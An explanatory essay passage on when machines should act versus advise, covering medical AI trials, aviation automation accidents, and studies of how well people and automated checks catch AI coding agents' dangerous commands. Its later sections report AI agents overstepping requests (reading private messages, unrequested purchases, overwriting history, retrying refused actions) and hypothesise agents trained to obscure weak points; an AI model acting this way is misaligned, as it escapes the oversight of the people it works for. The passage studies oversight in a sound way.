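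The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy did improve when they saw the clinical history, which the AI never had. The radiologists did move their estimates toward the AI's predictions. This made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when it was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out.

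Agarwal and colleagues explain this by two errors in how people combine evidence. Their model can be written in a simplified form:

log(final odds) = log(own odds) + b × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is if the patient has the condition than if not, given what the radiologist already knows. A radiologist who weighs this evidence correctly has b = 1, while one who trusts the AI too much has a b above 1 and one who trusts it too little has a b below 1.

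Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of a condition at 1 to 4, or 20%. The AI has picked up something she missed, and this new evidence should multiply the odds by 9, raising them to 9 to 4, or 69%. If she gives the AI's evidence half the proper weight (b = 0.5), she multiplies the odds by only 3, the square root of 9, and ends up at 3 to 4, or 43%. If she treats patients only above 50%, she won't treat this one, just as she wouldn't have without the AI. Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting alone wastes some of the AI's advice but doesn't make decisions worse than they would be without the AI.

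Double counting can make people's decisions worse. Suppose the radiologist and the AI have both noticed the same faint shadow, and she has already allowed for it in reaching odds of 1 to 2, or 33%. The AI's prediction would have a strength of 4 on its own, but here it adds no new information, so its strength is 1 and her odds should stay the same. If she counts it as an independent opinion, her odds become 4 to 2, or 67%, and she treats a patient she would otherwise have left alone. Even if she gave it half weight, she would reach 50%.

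The radiologists' answers fit a model in which they make both errors. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) supports the point about double counting in theory by giving conditions under which informative advice makes decisions strictly worse. In an experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants also gave an AI too little weight, although it was often more accurate than they were.

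But people who underweight AI advice on average can still make serious mistakes by following it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms, 12 of them with deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI. Inexperienced readers gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These drops show strong automation bias. The suggestion was a definite category, which may be harder to resist than the probabilities in the chest X-ray study.

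So telling radiologists to trust the AI more, or less, would fix one kind of mistake and worsen another. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital should send most cases either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI without a radiologist, as long as people combine evidence this badly. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with the AI's advice. In an interview for Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring suggested that a somewhat weaker AI that relies on information the person has not seen could help more than a stronger one that studies the same image.

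### Treatments that a machine adjusts by itself

For some treatments, researchers have compared a machine that acts on its own with people who decide for themselves. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin every day, and both too much and too little are dangerous. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown and colleagues (2019) gave 168 patients a glucose sensor and an insulin pump. One group read the sensor and adjusted their own doses, while a program adjusted the other group's insulin automatically, though those patients still had to enter their meals. Patients with the program kept their glucose in the target range 71% of the time, up from 61% before the trial, while those who decided for themselves stayed at 59%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or more than two and a half hours a day.

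A trial of oxygen treatment had a similar result. L'Her and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic versus manual oxygen administration in the emergency department*, assigned 187 patients to have either a machine or the staff adjust their oxygen for three hours. Blood oxygen was in the target range 81% of the time with the machine and 51% with the staff.

These trials do not quite compare direct action with advice. The diabetes patients saw their glucose readings but no recommended dose, and the emergency staff had no program advising them. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from better calculations, which an advisory program could also provide. But advice would hardly be practical for insulin, because the program recalculates the dose every five minutes. That would mean 288 recommendations a day, many while the patient was asleep.

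Both machines also get quick feedback on their mistakes, which a diagnostic program lacks. If the insulin program gives slightly too little, the sensor shows glucose rising within minutes and the program can give more. Each adjustment is small and aims at a number the machine can measure, so the next reading shows a mistake before it grows. A diagnosis is usually one large decision, and no sensor measures how wrong it was. A doctor who sends a patient home with the wrong diagnosis may learn of it weeks later or never.

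Some errors cause harm even with feedback. A pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered, and a faulty sensor will give the program wrong readings on every cycle until somebody notices. Programs that act directly in such treatments therefore still need alarms, dose limits and a patient who knows how to take over.

Quick feedback may help people advised by an AI as well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of earlier experiments, found tentative evidence that results were better when people learned whether their decisions had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results when people also got this feedback, and worse results when they did not. People probably need to see an adviser fail before they can learn when to overrule it, and in much of medicine they seldom see this.

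### Mammography

In breast screening, an AI can take over part of the diagnostic job by determining how many radiologists read each mammogram. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to a version in which an AI first scored each image from 1 to 10. Images with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one, and the AI also marked suspicious areas.

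Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that radiologists working with the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and did 44% less reading. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the better test is the number of interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening and before the next one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This shows that screening with AI was no more than 20% worse, the margin set in advance, but the difference is too small to show that it was better. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Healthy women were no more likely to get a false alarm.

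MASAI had no AI-only group, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, Dembrower and colleagues found in an earlier Swedish study that AI alone and AI with one radiologist each matched two radiologists.

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot and colleagues, 2026) reports a Spanish trial that compared ordinary double reading with an AI strategy on the same 31,301 women. In the AI strategy, the AI declared low-risk images normal without any radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. This strategy needed 63.6% less reading and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. It also called 14.8% more women back for further tests, an increase too large to meet the trial's standard for recalls.

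In narrower screening jobs, an AI can even work without a specialist checking its results. Sánchez describes a trial in which an AI screened 900 diabetic patients for eye disease this way. It caught 87.2% of the cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the patients without the disease, which met the targets set beforehand.

An AI that performs well in one place may not perform as well in another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools tests of AI working alone and reports an average score of 0.89 for ranking mammograms with cancer above those without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a new screening programme, the score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96, so a hospital would have to test the AI on its own patients before letting it clear anyone.

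Still, the screening trials offer a better model than giving every reader advice on every case. In these trials, the AI sorted the images so that people could focus on those where their attention was most likely to matter. This fits the findings that radiologists had difficulty combining evidence and that people and AI did better when they divided the work.

### Real patients, newer models and rare failures

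Most of the evidence on language models comes from written cases or simulated patients. A written case leaves out much of what a physician contributes, such as noticing that a patient is playing down a symptom. It also leaves out the pressure of a crowded waiting room, which gives physicians less time to question the AI's advice. The trials were too short to show whether physicians lose skills when they rely on AI, and few measured whether patients lived longer or suffered less.

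The models are old as well. Goh and colleagues ran their trial in late 2023, and the nerve and muscle trial and the simulated consultations both used models of the GPT-4o generation in early 2025. Current models are far more capable, so a score of 0.70 for an AI working alone is a poor guide to what one would achieve now. Better models should give better advice, but they should also more often be better than the people they advise, and in those cases human involvement has tended to lower accuracy. The mammography trial, MASAI, also tested an AI version that its maker has since replaced. The newer version gives its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening detects, up from 87.1%, but does no better on interval cancers, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

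The strongest arguments for keeping a person involved concern rare and severe failures, and these trials are far too small to measure them. If an AI handles n cases without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 260 consultations without a serious failure, that upper limit is about one in 87. Lowering it to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 cases without a serious failure. Showing reliably that a human check cuts serious failures from two in 10,000 cases to one would take roughly 235,000 cases in each group, more than four times as many as in each MASAI group. Even a trial that large could miss failures that occur only in unfamiliar conditions.

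## What has aviation learned from machines that warn and machines that act?

Aviation has better evidence on rare disasters than medical trials do, because government investigators use flight recorders to reconstruct serious airline accidents second by second and publish their findings. To keep an aircraft from hitting another aircraft or the ground, engineers have also built some systems that warn the pilot and others that fly the escape manoeuvre themselves.

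### Mid-air collisions

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic controllers. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. TCAS uses these replies to calculate how soon each aircraft will reach its closest point. If that time is short, a voice in the cockpit announces "traffic, traffic" so that the pilots look for the other plane. If the danger continues, they hear a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb, climb". When both aircraft have TCAS, their units coordinate by radio so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

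On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots approached each other at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. One controller in Zurich was working alone while a colleague rested. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, records that both crews heard TCAS announce "traffic, traffic" 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the controller began telling the Tupolev to descend, and its crew had just started to do so when its TCAS sounded "climb, climb". A copilot pointed out the contradiction. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, the controller repeated the order, and the Tupolev kept descending.

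The Boeing's pilots had heard "descend, descend" at the same moment as the Tupolev's crew heard "climb", and they responded within about two seconds. So both aircraft were descending when they collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people. Either the controller's order or the TCAS advice could have prevented the collision if both crews had followed the same one. The Tupolev was by then about 1,100 feet below its original altitude, so it would have passed beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level, and it would have passed safely above the descending Boeing if it had climbed as TCAS advised.

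The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the danger too late, and the Tupolev's crew flew against the TCAS advice. It also found that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators as saying that the system's design allowed only one procedure after an advisory, which was to follow it. The pilot James Albright adds in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (2012) that American rules already gave TCAS advisories priority over the controller's instructions. About a year and a half before the collision, two Japanese airliners with 677 people on board had narrowly missed each other in much the same way.

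International rules now tell pilots to follow a TCAS resolution advisory even if a controller orders the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. TCAS is still advisory in that a pilot moves the controls, but it now has most of the decision authority. In 2009 European regulators approved an Airbus system, first for the A380, that flies the TCAS manoeuvre itself if the autopilot is on. Pilots sometimes respond late or pull too hard, which can injure passengers or create a new conflict with a third aircraft. Since the rules already oblige pilots to obey, leaving the manoeuvre to them risks these errors and preserves little real choice. With the Airbus system, they can still disconnect the autopilot if the advice is plainly wrong.

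### Flying into the ground

A crew can also fly a working aircraft into a mountain they don't know is there. The engineer Mica Endsley's slides *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* describe how this happened to an airliner that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots typed "R" into the flight computer to select a nearby radio beacon called Rozo, but the computer's database used that letter for a beacon near Bogotá. The plane turned left, away from Cali, and the crew didn't notice for more than a minute. They spent several minutes working out what had happened, then turned back toward Cali while still descending among mountains.

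A ground-proximity warning sounded about 12 seconds before impact. The pilots applied full power and pulled up, but they did not retract the speed brakes, wing panels that increase drag and reduce lift. The crash killed 159 people. Newer warning systems compare the plane's position with a map of the terrain and usually give an airliner's crew at least half a minute of warning. That is normally enough time to respond if the pilot is awake and believes the warning.

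Fighter pilots often have much less time. They dive toward targets on purpose, and hard turns can drain blood from the brain and make them faint. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), flights into terrain account for 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The US Air Force therefore began fitting the F-16 with an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) in 2014. The system continually predicts the path the jet would follow if it pulled up immediately and compares that path with a terrain map. When the path barely clears the terrain, the system rolls the jet upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. The version for the newer F-35 first prompts the pilot to act and takes over only if the pilot does not, according to *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* (Host).

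Air Force Magazine reports that the system made its first save by pulling a jet out of a steep strafing attack "at the very last possible second". Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes another case, in which it rescued a trainee who had lost consciousness. No warning would have woken him in time. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) officially counts 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, most recently in July 2020.

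AFRL helped develop Auto-GCAS, and its count does not show how often the system took over when the pilot was about to pull up anyway. Before the system entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter fleet. By the 3/n rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560. But a failed pull-up would usually leave the pilot in the same danger as before, so a system that sometimes fails can still save many lives. An unnecessary pull-up close to the ground or to another jet could be more harmful.

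Auto-GCAS also has an advantage in timing. A jet in a steep dive might lose 200 metres of altitude every second, so a pilot who takes two seconds to hear a warning, understand it and pull back the stick loses 400 metres. A useful warning has to sound at least two seconds before the jet must start to pull up, when many pilots still have the dive under control. Those pilots would hear a lot of unnecessary warnings and might learn to ignore them. An automatic system can wait until almost no pilot would want to continue the dive, so it interferes less often with deliberate flying.

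### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows how a machine that acts directly can cause an accident. Its larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, made the nose tend to rise in certain steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wings. The plane had a vane on each side of its nose to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

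On a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the vane that MCAS was using read far too high. MCAS pushed the nose down shortly after take-off, when the planes had little altitude to lose. The pilots could stop each push with a switch on the control column, but if the false reading persisted, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switch. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

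Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Indonesia's accident investigators listed this lack of guidance and MCAS's reliance on one sensor among nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash. The crew could have stopped MCAS with a pair of switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. Different pilots had used them on the same aircraft the previous day and landed safely, though they had no better explanation of the fault. The Ethiopian crew also used the switches, but by then the plane was flying so fast that they apparently could not turn the stabiliser back by hand. They restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

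Before American regulators let the MAX fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS in three ways. The software now compares the readings from both vanes and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle rises too far, and it can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up with the control column. Boeing also had to train pilots on the system. MCAS still acts without the pilots' approval, so the regulators evidently found fault with the original design rather than with automatic action itself.

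### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night when ice blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. According to AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), which summarizes the French investigators' findings, the measured speeds stopped agreeing and the autopilot switched off. The flight controls also changed to a mode with fewer automatic protections. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, so two copilots had to fly the plane by hand at high altitude.

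One of Flight 447's copilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, meaning that air no longer flowed over the wings well enough to hold it up. To recover from a stall, a pilot has to lower the nose. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither copilot had trained to fly the jet by hand at high altitude or with unreliable airspeed readings, and neither called for the procedure for such readings. The plane left its safe flying range less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and all 228 people on board died when the plane hit the Atlantic.

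AeroSafety World (2012) reports that the pilots may have thought the warning was false, or mistaken the stalled plane's shaking for a sign that it was going too fast. The warning was also confusing because it stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computer rejected it as invalid, and returned when a pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the correct response. Lowering the nose could therefore seem to set off the warning.

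The autopilot's handing over control was not obviously a mistake. It no longer had a reliable airspeed reading, and if it had acted on a false one, it might have done what MCAS did nine years later. The trouble was that the handover gave the crew a confusing problem without warning after hours of uneventful flight. Auto-GCAS reverses the roles. The pilot flies, and in an emergency the machine takes over for a few seconds, then hands back a jet that is climbing away from the ground.

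### The out-of-the-loop problem

Researchers call the difficulty of taking over from a machine the out-of-the-loop problem. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) quotes a 1995 definition by Endsley and Kiris, who described the problem as the loss of one or more levels of situation awareness. These levels are perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. The Air France pilots could hear an alarm and see their altitude falling, but they did not understand that the plane had stalled. Endsley and Kiris tested the idea with a navigation task in which an expert system, an early kind of AI, helped people make decisions. When the system failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide, most likely because they had been watching the system's choices instead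 of working through the problem.

A machine can also hide a growing problem by compensating for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 that was gradually losing power in one engine. The autopilot kept correcting for the uneven thrust, so the pilot did not notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer correct enough and the jet fell thousands of feet.

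Inattention makes this worse. Gouraud and colleagues describe an experiment in which volunteers caught more than 70% of engine faults when they monitored the engines themselves, but far fewer when automation did the monitoring and they had two other tasks. The drop disappeared when supervising the automation was their only task. This is discouraging for any organisation that plans to have staff supervise an AI alongside their ordinary work, since organisations usually use AI to save staff time.

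The best-known summary of such experiments is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies by Linda Onnasch and three colleagues. It found that more automation improves performance while the machine works and harms it when the machine fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Because few studies reported comparable effect sizes, Onnasch's team ranked the conditions within each study from least to most automated and from worst to best performance. They then measured how well the rankings agreed, from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (same order). The average was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after people had to take over from failed automation.

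The contrast was greatest in studies that compared a machine that only analysed information with one that also recommended or chose an action. Those studies averaged +0.68 and −0.90. People who still have to work out what to do keep enough understanding to manage without the machine. The −0.90 is weak evidence because only two of those studies measured performance after a failure, and most of the 18 studies tested students rather than professionals. The result matters for the advisory role because an AI that recommends an action falls in the riskier group, even if a person always makes the final choice.

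Professionals may cope better. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and found no support for the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test, because a valve in the simulated plant failed while the software that guided operators through their procedures kept working. Better software might well help operators deal with a broken valve, but that doesn't show how they manage when the software itself fails. The study also had only eight crews per condition, and the operators' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how far the effect applies in real workplaces.

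Making the choice oneself may not always be enough either. Kaber and Endsley had 30 students play a simple game at ten levels of automation. The students had to remove moving targets from a screen before the targets reached the centre. They did best when they chose the targets and the computer helped carry out their choices, and worse when the computer also helped plan the strategy. But Endsley's slides show that when the automation failed, students were slowest to recover if they had been lining up tasks in advance for the computer to process. These students had made every decision, but some time before they had to take over.

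The problem in these findings comes mainly from automation that does the routine work for long periods and leaves the exceptions to a person, whose [flying skills may also have faded](#) for lack of practice. Auto-GCAS also chooses an action and carries it out, but its pilots stay in the loop because they fly the jet themselves until the last second.

### Conditions for letting a machine act

The cases differ in how much time people had, how well the machine could sense the situation, what it did and whether people could stop it.

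| System | Time for a person to respond | What the system relied on | What it did | Could the pilots stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS at Überlingen | 36 seconds from the first instruction | Replies from the other aircraft | Told one crew to climb and the other to descend | Yes, they flew the manoeuvre |
| Auto-GCAS | Often a second or two | Navigation data and a terrain map | Pulled up once, then returned control | Yes |
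| MCAS as first built | Five seconds between pushes | One vane | Pushed the nose down repeatedly | Yes, but nobody had told them about the system |
| Autopilot on Air France 447 | Less than a minute before control was lost | Several speed sensors that iced up together | Switched itself off | They already had full control |

Direct action has the clearest advantage when a person can't respond in time. A trained pilot who has half a minute can follow an instruction, and the main risk is confusion about whose instruction to follow. A warning is almost useless if the pilot has only one second or is unconscious. But a short deadline alone does not justify direct action, because it also leaves people no time to correct the machine. MCAS acted quickly in a situation where doing nothing would have been safe.

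Good sensing therefore matters more when there is less time. Adding sensors helps only if they are unlikely to fail together. The A330 had three sets of speed sensors, and ice affected them at the same time. Checking an AI's conclusion with a second copy of the same model has a similar weakness, because both copies can make the same mistake.

A narrow action is easier to test. Auto-GCAS makes one kind of manoeuvre and then stops, and engineers could repeat that manoeuvre more than a thousand times in testing. MCAS also had a narrow job, but it could repeat its action until the total effect was much larger than the effect of a single push. A limit on each action is not enough if the machine can keep repeating it. The furniture maker's managers would make the same mistake if they let the assistant pay any invoice under €2,000 but set no limit on how many it could pay in a day.

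An override has to work in the conditions where people will need it. Defence Blog reports that pilots can override Auto-GCAS. The MAX's cut-off switches worked, but crews had to diagnose an unfamiliar fault among several alarms before they knew to use them, and on the Ethiopian flight the switches alone were no longer enough. An override also lets people reject a machine's correct instruction, as the Tupolev's crew did. Overrides are most useful when pilots know beforehand what the machine will do, in which situations it can be wrong, and which instruction takes priority.

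Few jobs for AI agents meet these conditions as well as pulling an aircraft up to avoid the ground does. An agent that manages a company's software may take thousands of different actions, and its mistakes may take weeks to show, as a wrong diagnosis can. But people can often separate a narrow protective action from the rest of the job. The furniture maker could let its assistant hold any payment to a new bank account for a day without asking, and still require the clerk's approval to send the money. A mistaken hold would delay a supplier's payment by a day, and the clerk could lift it with a phone call.

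## How many dangerous actions does human approval stop?

The furniture maker's clerk protects the company only by refusing wrong payments. The share of wrong payments the clerk refuses is the detection rate, and if it is low, requiring the clerk's approval gives little protection. Anthropic has measured this rate for users of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a programmer's computer, and found that users stopped about one dangerous command in seven.

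Claude Code used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most subscribers. In this mode, a separate AI model reads each command and blocks any that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. When a command is blocked, Claude usually finds a safer approach or asks the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the change.

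### The swapped command

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was changed, so the dangerous command did not run. Anthropic also ran its automated check on the same commands.

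The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also published how often the testers and the check disagreed, and the other figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Organisations that keep a person behind an automated check usually hope that the person will catch what the check misses. Here the check missed 116 dangerous commands, and people caught 6 of them, about 5%. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that the check missed were probably harder for people to recognise too. Because people caught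 so few, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. It might be lower in real use because of automation bias, since someone who knows that a check has already cleared a command has less reason to read it.

People also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. This fits what programmers call approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

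Apart from being tired, people may approve dangerous actions because they have learned that clicking "yes" is nearly always right. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, and most prompts are probably for harmless commands. Research on baggage screening supports this explanation. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people find a smaller share of threats, and decide faster that an image is clear, when 2% of images contain a threat than when 50% do.

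Some approval prompts are hard to judge even when read carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the incidents.

People can catch many more dangerous actions when they understand the approval requests and expect some to be wrong. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who reviewed each action separately blocked 59.6% of these seven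 actions. They read plain descriptions instead of computer commands, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one planted command in a whole session.

Asking people about fewer actions did not help in Yan's experiment. For a second group, a model approved eight of the necessary actions and left people to decide on the other ten, including all seven that went too far. People blocked 53.9% of those seven. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and did worse than the group asked about every action. Most of their rules told the agent to ask first, and when it asked about an action that went too far, they approved it two thirds of the time.

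### How far the experiment can be trusted

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial interest in showing that it can run with fewer interruptions, since users who turn on auto mode also produce more. The testers were working on code that was not theirs, and a mistake would not have harmed them. A programmer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Both should have made the commands easier to catch.

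The 89% is also incomplete without a false alarm rate, because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version blocked 0.4% of the harmless commands among 10,000 real ones from the company's own staff. That version also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. People have an advantage in such cases because they know what they meant, but this helps them little when a command is obviously dangerous.

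Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a severity of at least 7 out of 10, about as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

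This comparison agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in their tasks or caution. Both figures are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that mode's percentage would fall even if no harm had been prevented.

Independent research finds similar lapses. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 programmers worked with an agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The programmers missed the defect in 43 of 71 tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence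 at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, the programmer Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests won't produce safe behavior, but points out that the check would still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense only if people read those few requests more carefully than the rest, and high stakes don't guarantee that they will. In the developer survey, people who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than others did for six of the seven types of action.

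### Single commands and whole plans

Users of Claude Code reject 3% of single permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Part of this gap is unrelated to danger. Most single commands give people no reason to object, and people may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design, so neither figure measures the share of dangerous actions that users catch. Still, the 39% rejection rate shows that users read plans and feel free to disagree with them, while the experiment suggests that they often don't read commands.

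A plan is also easier to judge than a command. A programmer can tell whether "copy the customer records to the new database, then delete the old one" is what they wanted, but the command that does the deleting may be one dense line whose effect depends on files the prompt doesn't show. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that people get the most information from plans and previews of changed files, and the least from single-line commands, which are the most common design in real products.

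Approving a plan doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they stepped in because an agent had changed more than they requested. Each action still has to be compared with the plan, and software is better suited to this than people, who tire. But the software needs more information than the command itself. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the user's files, then shows an automated approver what changed. On tasks where the harm was hidden in the tools a command used, 7.8% ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% for each of six existing systems. A human approver could use the same report.

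These results favour asking people about goals, plans and a few serious consequences, and leaving routine commands to software. People could also give more useful refusals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that tools distinguish between refusing one action and rejecting the whole approach. Otherwise an agent refused permission to delete a file with one command might try another.

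### Does supervising agents wear people down?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents damages the abilities that supervision requires. Nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so testing it before release can't replace supervising it while it works. But supervisors have to pursue their own goals, follow a fast stream of plans and commands, and judge each request as an expert would. The agent also takes over the work that built their expertise and kept them aware of the situation. The more people use agents, the less able they are to supervise them, and they are least prepared for the rare failures that matter most.

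Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate systems partly on user approval. Tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, so training could favour agents that write confident summaries over ones that make their weak points easy to find.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. In Anthropic's experiment, detection fell within a session, and research on the out-of-the-loop problem supports the claim that people lose awareness. The evidence for lasting damage comes largely from self-reports and from tasks other than supervising agents, and the feedback loop is still a hypothesis.

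One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise a step in a plan already under way. They also think agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. Their reply is only partly convincing, because Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Those users may have adapted by watching for trouble instead of approving each step.

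Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary, but they point out that explanations can be wrong or discourage independent thought, and that no interface can make up for exhaustion or missing expertise. Some people think supervision will become unnecessary once agents reliably share human aims, but Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this will happen. METR's doubts about ruling out misalignment support this reply.

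Anthropic's results suggest a harder objection to the proposal by Mitchell and colleagues, which is to automate checks that need no judgment and leave the rest to people with better support. The automated check in Claude Code does judge context, and its detection rate on the planted commands was more than six times the human rate, a gap that better support would have to close. Their case is stronger for errors that the check can't recognise, including any it shares with the agent because both are similar AI models.

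### Keeping reviewers attentive

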